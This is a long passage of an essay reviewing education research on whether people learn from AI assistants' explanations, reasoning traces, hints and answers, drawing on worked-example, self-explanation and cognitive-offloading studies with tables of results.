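The framework predicts that people learn more at each higher level of engagement. Reading an assistant's displayed reasoning requires only the passive level. Conversation with the assistant makes the interactive level possible, but a user who types "what's the next step?" and copies the reply hasn't gone beyond the active level.

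*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* studied people playing games with an assistant. In its Othello experiment, participants who asked directly for solutions tended to play worse later without help (a correlation of −0.22). Later play was also somewhat worse when the assistant had given the next move (−0.24) and somewhat better when it had explained the current position (+0.23). These correlations are weak, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask for the move.

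Cognitive apprenticeship comes closer to what optimists have in mind. In the 1980s, Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman proposed teaching school subjects the way craftsmen teach a trade. Students can't watch thinking as an apprentice watches carpentry, so the expert solves problems aloud. The student then tries similar problems while the expert coaches and gradually withdraws the help.

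A reasoning trace partly resembles the demonstration at the start of this process, but it lacks the coaching and withdrawal that follow. Chi, whom Bisra quotes, distinguishes thinking aloud, which only puts a person's thoughts into words, from self-explanation, which is an effort to understand. An expert who thinks aloud for a student usually adds explanations to help them, whereas training rewards a reasoning model for reaching the answer. Bisra also left out studies in which learners only watched someone else self-explain, so the gain of 0.55 doesn't show that watching helps.

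### When examples stop helping

Worked examples help beginners most. As people learn the method, the advantage shrinks and often becomes a disadvantage, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. The table gives results from Kalyuga's review in standard deviations, where a positive number means that people learned more from worked examples than from the alternative.

| Task | Alternative to examples | Less experienced | More experienced |
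|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs for relay circuits | Solving problems | +0.90 | +0.23 |
| Writing equations for relay circuits | Solving problems | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| Writing equations for relay circuits, another experiment | Exploring on screen | +0.69 | −0.33 |
| Using a database program | Exploring | +0.91 | −0.31 |
| Coordinate geometry | Solving problems | +1.20 | −0.36 |

In the three relay-circuit experiments, the same people took the test before and after intensive training. Those in the second row already knew something about the subject at the start, which may be why examples never helped them. Each number is imprecise because it comes from only 15 to 24 people, but in every row examples became less useful with experience. Kalyuga and colleagues, who ran one of the studies with trade apprentices, also found that the apprentices at first reported less mental load with examples.

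According to cognitive load theory, people who already have the schema for a problem must match each written step against what they know, which uses working memory without teaching them anything. They also miss the practice that would make them more fluent. Users of an assistant can avoid the matching by leaving the reasoning panel closed, but they still miss the practice.

The usual remedy is fading, in which the teacher gradually removes steps from the examples until the learner solves whole problems. The best timing depends on how much the learner already knows. In an experiment with engineering students that Kalyuga describes, beginners did slightly better with complete examples, each followed by a problem, than with faded ones (an effect size of 0.28), while more knowledgeable students did slightly better with faded ones (0.26). In a related study, beginners did much better with a slow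 move to problem solving (1.30), and more knowledgeable students did better with a fast one (0.47).

The order of example and problem also matters. *Effects of worked examples, example-problem, and problem-example pairs on novices' learning* found that beginners learned more from examples alone, or from an example followed by a problem, than from problems alone, but a problem followed by an example had no such advantage. This weighs against the common advice to try a question before asking the assistant, at least for complete beginners. The advice looks better for people with some knowledge, because the more knowledgeable engineering students did better when the problem came first (by 0.37).

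Teachers sometimes use flawed examples, which contain a wrong step that students have to deal with. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) pooled 177 results from 42 papers and found that flawed examples did only slightly better than correct examples or problem solving (an effect size of 0.14). Flawed examples worked better when students explained the error or received an explanation of it. In mathematics, Barbieri and colleagues found larger effects for correct examples alone than for any use of incorrect ones.

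Flawed examples probably help mainly learners who know enough to see the flaw, since anyone else is just studying a wrong method. A teacher can reduce that risk by telling students that the example contains an error. When an AI assistant's reasoning includes a wrong step, users get no such warning unless the model corrects it.

### A trace beside a worked example

In a short logic problem, Dana, Eli and Fay run a race with no ties. Dana doesn't win, and Eli finishes directly behind Fay. In what order do they finish? The table shows three invented ways to present the solution.

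| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Raw reasoning trace | Dana isn't first, so Dana is second or third. Try second. Then Eli and Fay are first and third, but Eli has to be directly behind Fay, so no. Could they tie? No ties. Dana third, then. That leaves Fay first and Eli second. Check: Dana didn't win, Eli is right behind Fay. Good. Or start from Eli and Fay: they are first and second, or second and third. Second and third puts Dana first, which fails. Same answer: Fay, Eli, Dana. |
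| Worked example | Step 1: start with the clue that allows the fewest orders. Eli directly behind Fay allows two: Fay, Eli, Dana or Dana, Fay, Eli. Step 2: use the other clue to rule orders out. Dana didn't win, so the second order fails. Answer: Fay, Eli, Dana. |
| Example with a missing step | Step 1: start with the clue that allows the fewest orders. Eli directly behind Fay allows two: Fay, Eli, Dana or Dana, Fay, Eli. Step 2: use the other clue to rule orders out. Which order fails, and why? |

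The worked example is clearly structured. Its most useful advice is to start with the clue that allows the fewest orders, because this applies to many other puzzles. The trace doesn't include this advice. It starts with the less useful clue and uses the better one only as a check at the end. A reader could work out the rule by comparing the two attempts, but that takes self-explanation, which many learners don't do without a prompt.

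The trace is also nearly twice as long, and the difference would be far greater for a hard problem. Cognitive load theory predicts that the extra length will burden a beginner, which fits the low readability ratings that raw traces got in Bhambri and colleagues' study.

The best argument for the trace is that it includes dead ends. It shows an attempt to put Dana second, the contradiction that follows and the reason for it, so it is more like a flawed example with an explanation, the kind that works better. A beginner might learn from it that trying a case and rejecting it is a normal part of solving such problems. The worked example hides this because it goes straight to listing the possible orders. But readers of the trace don't know in advance that the attempt will fail, so they have to keep it in mind until it does.

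Teachers choose examples that show a method the class needs next, and they arrange them in a sensible order. An assistant's users see reasoning about whatever question they happen to ask. They probably care more about that question than students do about a teacher's example, which is an advantage, but they may not meet another problem of the same type for months.

Assistants also don't normally leave out more steps as the reader gains practice. Unless the user asks for hints, an assistant will usually give as full a solution to the tenth ordering puzzle as to the first. The version of the solution with a missing step makes the reader rule out an order and give the reason. This takes a few seconds and moves the reader from passive to constructive engagement. An assistant could easily produce this version, but a user has to ask for it or a developer has to build it into the product.

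After a worked example, a teacher usually sets an exercise, such as finding the order of three runners when Hana wasn't last and Ivo finished directly ahead of Gus. The answer is Hana, Ivo, Gus. After reading an AI assistant's reasoning trace, the user usually has no exercise to do, because they already have the answer. The lack of an exercise may matter less than it seems for a first lesson, since beginners also learned more from examples alone than from problems alone. But without an exercise, people can easily mistake following a solution for being able to produce one.

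### Which findings should carry over

The worked example effect should carry over to AI assistants when the user is a beginner who wants to learn. Someone who reads a clear, correct solution to a problem they care about is much like a student in these experiments, and will probably do better on similar problems afterwards. Whether a person or a machine wrote the solution shouldn't matter much, though only experiments with AI-written explanations can confirm that.

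This favours the well-written answer, and perhaps the reasoning summary, more than the raw trace. The trace adds the search for a solution, including false starts, checks and the reasons for choosing each step. There is little classroom evidence that people learn from reading about these things. Van Gog and colleagues found no benefit from added reasons, and flawed examples helped only a little.

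The effect should be smaller for people using AI assistants than for students in experiments. The students have set time aside to learn, and researchers choose the material for them. Most people who ask an assistant a question want the answer, and some never open the reasoning panel. The average gain of 0.48 is therefore closer to the most that could be expected than to a forecast. The gain from self-explanation applies only to users who produce explanations themselves.

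Many worked example experiments compare studying solutions with solving problems. But a user who would otherwise have dropped the question misses no practice by reading an assistant's reasoning, so anything they learn from it is a gain.

Most of the worked example research also concerns mathematics or technical subjects, where there is a definite method to learn. It offers little guidance on whether people who read an assistant's reasoning about a newspaper claim, such as that a speed limit prevented 20 crashes, would get better at judging the next such claim. Judging a new claim would be closer to far transfer, and even in algebra and physics, students who had studied examples often failed on problems that were only slightly different.

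The evidence is least encouraging for people who use assistants in their own field. A programmer with ten years' experience who reads an assistant's reasoning about a routine bug is like the trained apprentices, who learned more by solving problems themselves. Reading the reasoning may still be useful, for example for checking the fix, but it probably won't make them a better programmer.

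## Whether people learn from AI explanations

Research on worked examples can only suggest what people learn from an AI assistant, which usually gives its explanation along with the answer the user wanted. Several research groups have studied this more directly by showing people an AI's explanation and then testing them without it. The explanations were short and written for readers, so they resemble an assistant's ordinary answer more than its reasoning trace.

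### Better choices without learning

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed people two meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient such as fat or protein. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. The 24 questions, three on each of eight facts, were mixed together. People answered the first question on each fact without help, as a pre-test. They got some form of help on the second, the intervention. The third was a post-test, in which they applied the same fact to new meals, again without help.

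Each participant got three forms of help, each on different facts. With simple feedback, people chose a meal and then learned whether they were right. With explained feedback, they also read an explanation, such as the sentence about avocados. The third form was a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant, which the researchers changed between experiments. In the first experiment, it recommended a meal and gave the explanation before people chose. It was always right, but the researchers told participants that it was right only most of the time.

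The researchers scored learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved between pre-test and post-test. Someone who went from 50% to 75% correct scored (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If someone got worse, they divided the drop by the starting score. They scored the immediate benefit the same way, from pre-test to intervention. Each person answered only two or three questions per form of help at each stage, so scores can be positive by chance. Someone who always has a 70% chance of being right and learns nothing will average about 0.08 over two questions. A score above zero therefore doesn't show learning, and the useful comparison is between forms of help.

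| What the Meal Assistant did | People | Immediate benefit | Learning | Learning from simple feedback | Learning from explained feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended a meal and explained why | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Did the same, but only after people had chosen | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explained without recommending | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

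In the first experiment, people who got a recommendation and explanation clearly made better choices, but on the post-test they had learned no more than people who got simple feedback. People who got explained feedback, which used exactly the same sentences as the explanations, learned significantly more. So the explanations contained something to learn, but people who got the answer at the same time mostly didn't learn it.

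Other tasks have produced similar results. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) reports that explanations considerably improved how well people classified images with an AI's help but had no notable benefit for their longer-term knowledge. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes an experiment by Karny and colleagues on a decision task that changed over time. Assistance helped immediately, but the researchers detected neither learning nor loss of skill afterwards.

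### Leaving out the answer

When the Meal Assistant gave only the explanation, people learned. Someone who read that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates still had to work out which meal to choose. People chose better with this help than without it, and they learned about as much as from explained feedback. A replication with new volunteers supported all these conclusions. (The paper gives their number as 300 in the introduction and 270 in the results.)

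Gajos and Mamykina think people learned because they had to use the explanation to reach a decision, whereas a person who sees a recommendation can follow it and ignore the explanation. Their account fits Chi's scale of engagement, on which people learn more when they produce something that isn't in the text.

The evidence for leaving out the answer is good but not conclusive. The researchers compared explanations with and without a recommendation against feedback in separate experiments, and never randomly assigned people from one group to the two versions. Green arrows also pointed to the explanation when there was no recommendation and to the recommended meal when there was one, which may be part of the reason people read the explanation. The study took a median of six minutes, so it can't show whether people remembered the facts the next day.

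The benefit also varied with how much people enjoy thinking hard, which the researchers measured with a short questionnaire. People who scored high had a learning gain of 0.388 from explanations alone, compared with 0.255 for those who scored low. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned from feedback.

These questions were easy to finish once people had the explanation, since getting from the fact about milk to a meal takes one step. On a hard problem, an explanation without the answer could leave the user stuck. Giving a hint, or all but the last step, might work better, and an assistant can do either on request.

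An AI can also leave the reader some work by turning its explanation into a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. In an example from Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you*, someone claims that violent video games cause aggression because one player stabbed another after losing. In the question version, the AI asks whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays such games will be aggressive. People who got questions were better at spotting flawed statements than people who got no help and people who got ordinary explanations from an AI that was always right.

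This tested reasoning more fully than the nutrition questions did, but it measured people's judgments while they had the questions in front of them. It doesn't show whether they would have asked themselves such a question about the next claim.

Google and Eedi, a company with an online mathematics platform, ran a trial with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). Pupils who got help from LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors. The human tutors particularly praised the model's Socratic questions, which lead a pupil towards an answer without stating it. But LearnLM differed from the human tutors in many ways, so the trial can't show how much the questions contributed to the difference in results.

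### Explaining the user's likely mistake

A recommendation doesn't always prevent learning. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For Natalie, who is 62, not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI suggests pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of it. In a contrastive explanation, the AI compares pilates with a choice people are likely to make, in this case resistance training, and explains that resistance training may be better for muscle but pilates does more for flexibility.

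The researchers predicted the likely mistake with a model trained on choices other people had made without help. They randomly assigned people to five groups and analysed the results of 628 participants. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The table shows the share of correct answers on the last five questions, adjusted for scores on the first five.

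| Help on the 14 middle questions | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Comparison with a random exercise | 41% |
| Own choice first, then comparison with it | 43% |
| Comparison with the likely mistake | 47% |

People learned significantly more from explanations that addressed the likely mistake than from ordinary ones, though the 8-point difference is less than half a question out of five. People who got ordinary explanations didn't learn significantly more than people who got no help, which fits the nutrition results.

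Comparisons with the group that had no AI may slightly favour the AI groups. The researchers excluded people in the AI groups who got less than 20% right or chose the same exercise more than half the time, but they don't report doing the same for the group without AI. This wouldn't affect the comparison between the two types of explanation.

It is less clear why people learned here despite seeing the recommendation. Contrast alone can't be the reason, because the nutrition explanations also focused on the difference between the two options. Naming a common mistake may make people notice that they make it themselves. Or people may have learned through repetition, since each nutrition fact came up once with help, while the same considerations (how hard the exercise is, what the person wants from it, and where and with whom they like to exercise) recurred throughout the 14 questions.

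Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how much participants learned and how competent they felt. The better explanations also didn't make participants more critical of the AI, which was wrong on about 29% of questions. Participants accepted somewhat more than half of its wrong suggestions, whichever explanation they saw.

### Trying first

People are often advised to try a problem before asking an assistant. Gajos and Mamykina tested this with 268 people, who chose a meal, saw an AI's recommendation and explanation, and could then change their choice. They often switched to the right answer, but they learned no more than from simple feedback, which surprised the researchers.

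*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports a much better result. In the first experiment, about 1,200 online workers practised high school mathematics and then took a test without help. According to EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, they did two practice problems, played a game for a minute, then did two test problems. The problems were multiple choice and resembled those in the SAT, a US college entrance exam.

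Some participants had to try each practice problem before seeing the correct answer, and others saw the answer first. Within each group, people got only the answer, the answer with a standard explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4, or the answer with a customised one. For the customised explanations, the researchers told GPT-4 to act as a tutor and teach methods that are easy to remember, such as making up a convenient value for an unknown number. For example, to find the average speed of a car that makes a trip at 30 miles per hour and returns at 60, a learner can assume the trip is 60 miles each way. The car then covers 120 miles in three hours, so its average speed is 40 miles per hour.

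*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of how different academic fields use language models, gives approximate ranges for the scores on the final test:

| Shown during practice | Tried first | Saw the answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 52–55% | 50–52% |
| Answer and standard explanation | 65–70% | 50–55% |
| Answer and customised explanation | 65–70% | 55–60% |

Trying first and then reading an explanation raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 points. Trying first made little difference when people then saw only the answer, and explanations made little difference when people saw them before trying, although the customised ones may have helped somewhat. People also seem to have learned the methods themselves. According to EdTech Evolved, about half of those who read an explanation used its strategy on the test. This is near transfer, measured about a minute later.

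The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the nutrition experiment, one group chose first and then got explained feedback, while another chose first and then got a suggestion from the Meal Assistant with the same explanation. The feedback group learned nearly three times as much (0.354). The main difference is that they found out whether they had been right, while the other group's suggestion came from a system they thought might be wrong. Participants in the mathematics experiment also got the correct answer as a fact. So in both studies, people learned when they tried a question, found out the right answer and then read why.

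Gajos and Mamykina suggest other reasons, which their data can't rule out. People may pay more attention to information from human experts than from an AI, or to feedback on their performance than to optional advice. Participants may also have accepted or rejected the recommendation without thinking about the explanation.

Other research gives modest support to the idea that feedback matters. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice. When people got both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse. The support is only modest because the analysis compares different experiments and measures joint performance rather than what people learned.

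Prior knowledge may matter too. Complete beginners tend not to benefit from trying a problem before studying its solution, but the adults in the mathematics experiment had probably seen this material at school. Trying a problem could remind them of what they knew and show them where they got stuck, whereas people learn less from a wrong guess about the fat in two meals.

The advice to try first is probably sound for questions with a definite answer. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so users can check their own answers against the assistant's. The advice is less useful for questions such as whether a lower speed limit prevented 20 crashes. The assistant's view on such questions is more like the Meal Assistant's suggestion, and the user may simply accept or reject it.

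### Explanations that contain mistakes

An assistant's explanations are sometimes wrong, and users could learn the mistakes. Kumar and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which some explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who read these learned less than people who read correct explanations, but more than people who saw only the correct answer. A likely reason is that an explanation with a calculation error can still show the reader the right method.

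Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems. One group got no feedback, and the other three got language-model feedback that was always correct, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners whose feedback was always correct gained significantly more than those who got none, and so did learners whose feedback was always wrong. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time made no significant gain.

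The researchers think that learners who always got wrong feedback noticed the errors, which made them think harder. Those learners did spend more time and report more confusion than the group without feedback. This explanation would fit the research on flawed examples, which work better when students have to explain the error. The result for mixed feedback, if real, is the most worrying one for users of assistants, since occasional errors are easier to miss than constant ones. But each group had only about 63 people, so that result could be due to chance. The tests before and after the lesson also used the same questions, so the gains aren't evidence of transfer.

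Wrong explanations do more damage when people can't check them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people identified architectural styles with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations worsened their performance during the task and their ability to do it alone afterwards. Someone can check a multiplication by redoing it, but a beginner who reads that pointed arches are typical of Renaissance buildings can't tell from the explanation that this is false. Steinbach and colleagues also found that learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback.

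The risk therefore depends on the type of mistake and on the reader. An arithmetic slip in a displayed solution probably does little harm to a reader who follows it closely. A false fact or a wrong reason is worse, especially for the people who most need the explanation.

### Thinking aloud to the assistant

In all these experiments the researchers decided what people saw, but users of a real assistant decide what to ask, which may affect how much they learn. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* covers two studies in which people solved endgame puzzles in a board game while chatting with GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers gave the model the best next move and told it to coach participants but reveal the move if asked. Participants then solved similar puzzles alone. The first study used Connect Four, with 139 people. The second used Othello, with 111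 people who had the assistant and 100 who didn't.

In both games, people who more often put their own reasoning into words played better later. In Othello, this correlation was 0.36, stronger than the correlations between later play and what the assistant wrote.

The more often people asked the assistant for the move, the better they did while they had it (a correlation of 0.38), but the worse they did without it. One participant opened with "where?!" and followed up with "now?" four times in a 68-second conversation. This person narrowly won the puzzle, then did badly alone. Another asked about general principles, such as whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones, and lost heavily with the assistant. This person then tied for the best score in the study on the later puzzles, despite describing the assistant as unhelpful. The researchers chose these cases because they were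 extreme.

The study doesn't show that thinking aloud to an assistant builds skill, because participants chose how to talk to it and attentive players may simply talk more. The researchers adjusted for earlier skill, but they acknowledge that their measures of it barely predicted later performance even among people without an assistant, so the adjustment doesn't rule out this explanation.

The assistant's behaviour depends on the user's, so it isn't independent evidence either. When the researchers sent reworded versions of participants' messages to four models, direct requests for a move made the models more likely to supply one, and questions about the previous move led them to describe the board more. So the link between being given the next move and playing worse later (−0.24) may largely reflect the fact that people who asked for moves did worse. The link between being told about the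 current position and playing better later (0.23) is even less certain. It comes from an exploratory analysis, and the models that labelled the messages agreed only moderately with a human about which ones described the position.

Using an assistant had little effect on average compared with having none. In Othello, people who had used one finished the later games with 0.25 more discs out of 64, which could easily be chance. They still rated their success in those games higher than people who had not used one.

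People who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages did better than the group without an assistant, by 1.78 discs. The researchers interpret this as a gain, but the comparison is uneven because it sets the most talkative members of one group against everyone in the other, including people who would have been just as thoughtful with an assistant to talk to. A fairer test would randomly assign some users to explain each move before the assistant replies. The experiments on self-explanation make it fairly likely that explaining moves would help.

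Other studies have the same limitation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without an assistant. Those who had previously been given access to one scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain came mainly from people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Access was random, so the average gain is good evidence that an assistant can help people learn. But people chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have learned more because they were more motivated.

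In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), researchers varied how much it cost people solving logic puzzles to request help from a simulated assistant. People asked for more help when it was cheaper. Their later skill was more closely associated with how much reasoning they still did themselves than with how often they asked. This is encouraging for people who consult an assistant often but keep thinking, though the association may not be causal.

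### Full reasoning traces

No published experiment seems to have given people a model's full reasoning trace to learn from and then tested them without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) surveys work from 2023 to 2026, and the studies it compares all use unassisted tests to compare people who had access to AI with people who did not. Such studies can show whether having an assistant helps people learn, but not whether displaying its reasoning does. Researchers who have shown people traces have mostly measured trust, reliance on the answer or how readable people found the text.

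The nearest comparison is probably the one by Adewumi, Simistira Liwicki and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of MEGA*. They showed university students step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and solutions that combined such steps with Socratic questions, simple game elements and feedback. On the harder problems, students judged the combined style better for learning in 47.5% of cases and the step-by-step style in 26.67%. But students' opinions can be a poor guide to what they learned, and a step-by-step solution written for a student is much tidier than a reasoning trace.

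Existing experiments give conflicting hints about what a trace would do. A trace normally appears before the answer, so users who read along see the reasoning before the conclusion, like the people who got explanations without recommendations. However, users can just wait for the answer, and many won't open the panel at all. Once the answer appears, the trace is an explanation with a recommendation, and people learned little from explanations of that kind.

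False starts in a trace might work like contrastive explanations, since they show why a tempting approach fails. They would help most when the model happens to try the same wrong approach as the reader. Buçinca and colleagues had to collect data on people's choices to predict their mistakes. A strong model is unlikely to make a beginner's mistake on a school problem, so its false starts may not help beginners much.

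A small change to the mathematics experiment by Kumar and colleagues would test this directly. Participants would try a problem, see the correct answer, and then read either a trace, a summary of it or an explanation written for learners. Readers in the study by Bhambri and colleagues rated raw traces poorly, so the explanation would probably teach the most per minute of reading. The trace might still be better at teaching people to check their work, but detecting that would require a test with unfamiliar problems.

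## Cognitive offloading and unassisted performance

When an assistant answers a question, the user loses a chance to practise. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), a review by Risko and Gilbert, defines cognitive offloading as physical action that changes the information processing a task requires, so that the task takes less thought. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture, setting a phone reminder and, by extension, typing a question into a chatbot. Most offloading is sensible. People who set reminders may get worse at remembering appointments, but few would mind.

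Whether offloading harms learning depends on which part of a task a person offloads. A physics student who uses a calculator for arithmetic has more attention left for the physics, but a nine-year-old who uses one for long division doesn't practise the skill being taught. A person using an AI assistant can switch between these two kinds of offloading from one message to the next. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "answer offloading" for asking an assistant for the complete answer rather than for how to approach the problem. Answer offloading is harmful only if the person wants or needs the skill.

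### What a display adds and removes

Displayed reasoning could help or hinder learning. Someone who asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 can learn the Euclidean algorithm from the steps, but not from the answer "21" alone. However, a user who sees only the answer and wants to be sure of it has to check that 21 divides both numbers, and perhaps work out why nothing larger does. Showing the steps could reduce learning by removing the need for that work.

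Less effort doesn't always mean less learning. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people practised writing cover letters. Those who practised with an AI tool that showed them good examples put in less effort, but later wrote better letters without it than people who had searched the web or received feedback from human editors. The research on worked examples would predict this for people who haven't read many good cover letters.

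Displaying a model's reasoning can undermine its hints. The model may well have worked out the whole solution before giving a hint, and its trace would then contain it. A student who asked only how to begin could open the trace and read the rest. A company that wants its assistant to withhold answers so that users learn therefore probably has to hide some of the reasoning too.

### Ten minutes with an assistant

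Surveys have linked AI use to less critical thinking, but people choose how much they use AI, so surveys can't easily separate cause from effect. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* by randomly assigning people to have an assistant or not, in three online experiments with 1,222 participants in the US.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems of increasing difficulty, from ones like 5/6 − 1/3 to ones like (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). For the first 12 problems, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get a correct reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, but wrong answers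 carried no penalty and pay didn't depend on the score, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

The session took about 13 minutes. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a better design and ran a third version with reading questions from SAT practice material, five with the assistant and three without. The table shows how people did on the last three questions, when nobody had help.

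| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using the assistant | Solved, no assistant | Skipped, after using the assistant | Skipped, no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had just had access to the assistant solved significantly fewer problems alone. But the first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. To screen for basic fraction skills, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without an assistant but only 6 of the 191 with one, so the assistant group kept weak participants of the kind excluded from the other group.

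In the repeat experiment, everyone first did three easy problems alone, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, or about a fifth of one problem out of three. The gap in skipping fell to 3 points, which could easily be chance. So the evidence that people did worse alone is fairly good, but the evidence that they gave up more is weaker and rests mainly on the reading experiment, where the researchers also counted any answer that took less than five seconds as a skip.

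The people without an assistant also practised under good conditions. They tried each problem and saw the correct solution if they got it wrong, which is close to the sequence that worked best in Kumar and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

Ten minutes with an assistant is unlikely to have made anyone forget how to do fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that working alone feels slower and harder once people have seen an assistant finish a task in seconds, and that people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they can do, so they get discouraged sooner. Another possible explanation is that the assistant group had less practice or was annoyed to lose the assistant without notice. The researchers tested people straight away, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next morning.

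### Hints and answers

At the end of the repeated fractions experiment, the researchers asked people who had the assistant how they had used it. The table compares their unassisted scores with those of people who never had an assistant. Changes are in percentage points, measured from scores on the three easy problems at the start.

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved alone | Change | Skipped |
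|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | −11 | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | +5 | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | +11 | 7% |
| None available | 277 | 77% | +1 | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people with no assistant, and the loss was concentrated among those who asked for answers. That would be expected if asking for answers caused the loss, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have already differed. The 37 people who ignored the assistant (third row) scored 12 points higher than people who never had one, though their experience was almost the same. They were probably better at fractions or liked them more, and the people who asked for answers may have been worse or less interested. The groups didn't differ significantly on the three easy problems, but that is too limited a test to rule out such differences.

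Bastani and colleagues compared chatbot hints with chatbot answers in an autumn 2023 experiment with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took up four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the semester's mathematics. One group practised with GPT Base, a plain chatbot. Another used GPT Tutor, which teachers had helped design and which gave hints instead of answers. The rest had their textbooks and notes.

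*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared students who practised with a plain chatbot, a hint-giving tutor or a textbook. Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group in practice, but 17% worse in the exam, which they took without it. Students with the hint-giving tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same as the textbook group in the exam. The researchers conclude that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". Maier and colleagues note that most of the practice conversations with it included at least one request for a solution.

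This is stronger evidence than the fractions experiments, because these students were learning new material from their own curriculum. It also shows that practice scores are a poor measure of learning, since the tutor group scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice but no higher on the exam. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that students who used AI, even the high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

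The hint-giving tutor also differed from the plain chatbot in what teachers had put into it, so the hints may not be the only cause of the result. Still, the result is encouraging for products that work similarly, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode and Gemini's Guided Learning. Maier and colleagues note that withholding answers can discourage weaker students, and that people can get around it by using an assistant that gives answers.

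Hints had less encouraging results in a university course. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, studied 148 students who were learning to write mathematical proofs. (The methods section says that 155 students started and 145 finished.) The students got two tools. One was a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to ask questions and give partial hints, and it never gave away an answer in 80 randomly chosen sessions. The other commented on proofs that students had already drafted. Half of the students got the tools after their first midterm exam and half after their second.

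While only one group had the tools, its homework scores were about 2.7 points higher, and the difference disappeared once everyone had them. On the second midterm, that group scored 2.3 points lower than the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain on homework, which the group did with the tools, didn't carry over to the exam. Students could also use other resources for homework, possibly including other chatbots, so this wasn't a strict comparison of AI with no AI.

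Among students with access to both tools, those who used the chatbot more did worse on the third midterm, by about 3 points for every 100 messages, after adjustment for their previous exam score and confidence in their ability. Using the proof reviewer was not associated with lower scores. Chen and colleagues think the reviewer may be safer because students have to write something before it responds. This is plausible and fits the research on self-explanation. But the researchers acknowledge that struggling students used the chatbot more, and adjusting for one earlier exam and a confidence survey can't fully account for that.

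### Discouraging people from asking

If people ask for too much help, a designer could penalize each request. In the logic-puzzle experiment from *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 124 people had to put six objects in order from five clues. They did puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point. Each request for help revealed the position of one randomly chosen object and lowered the score by either 0.1 or 0.18 points.

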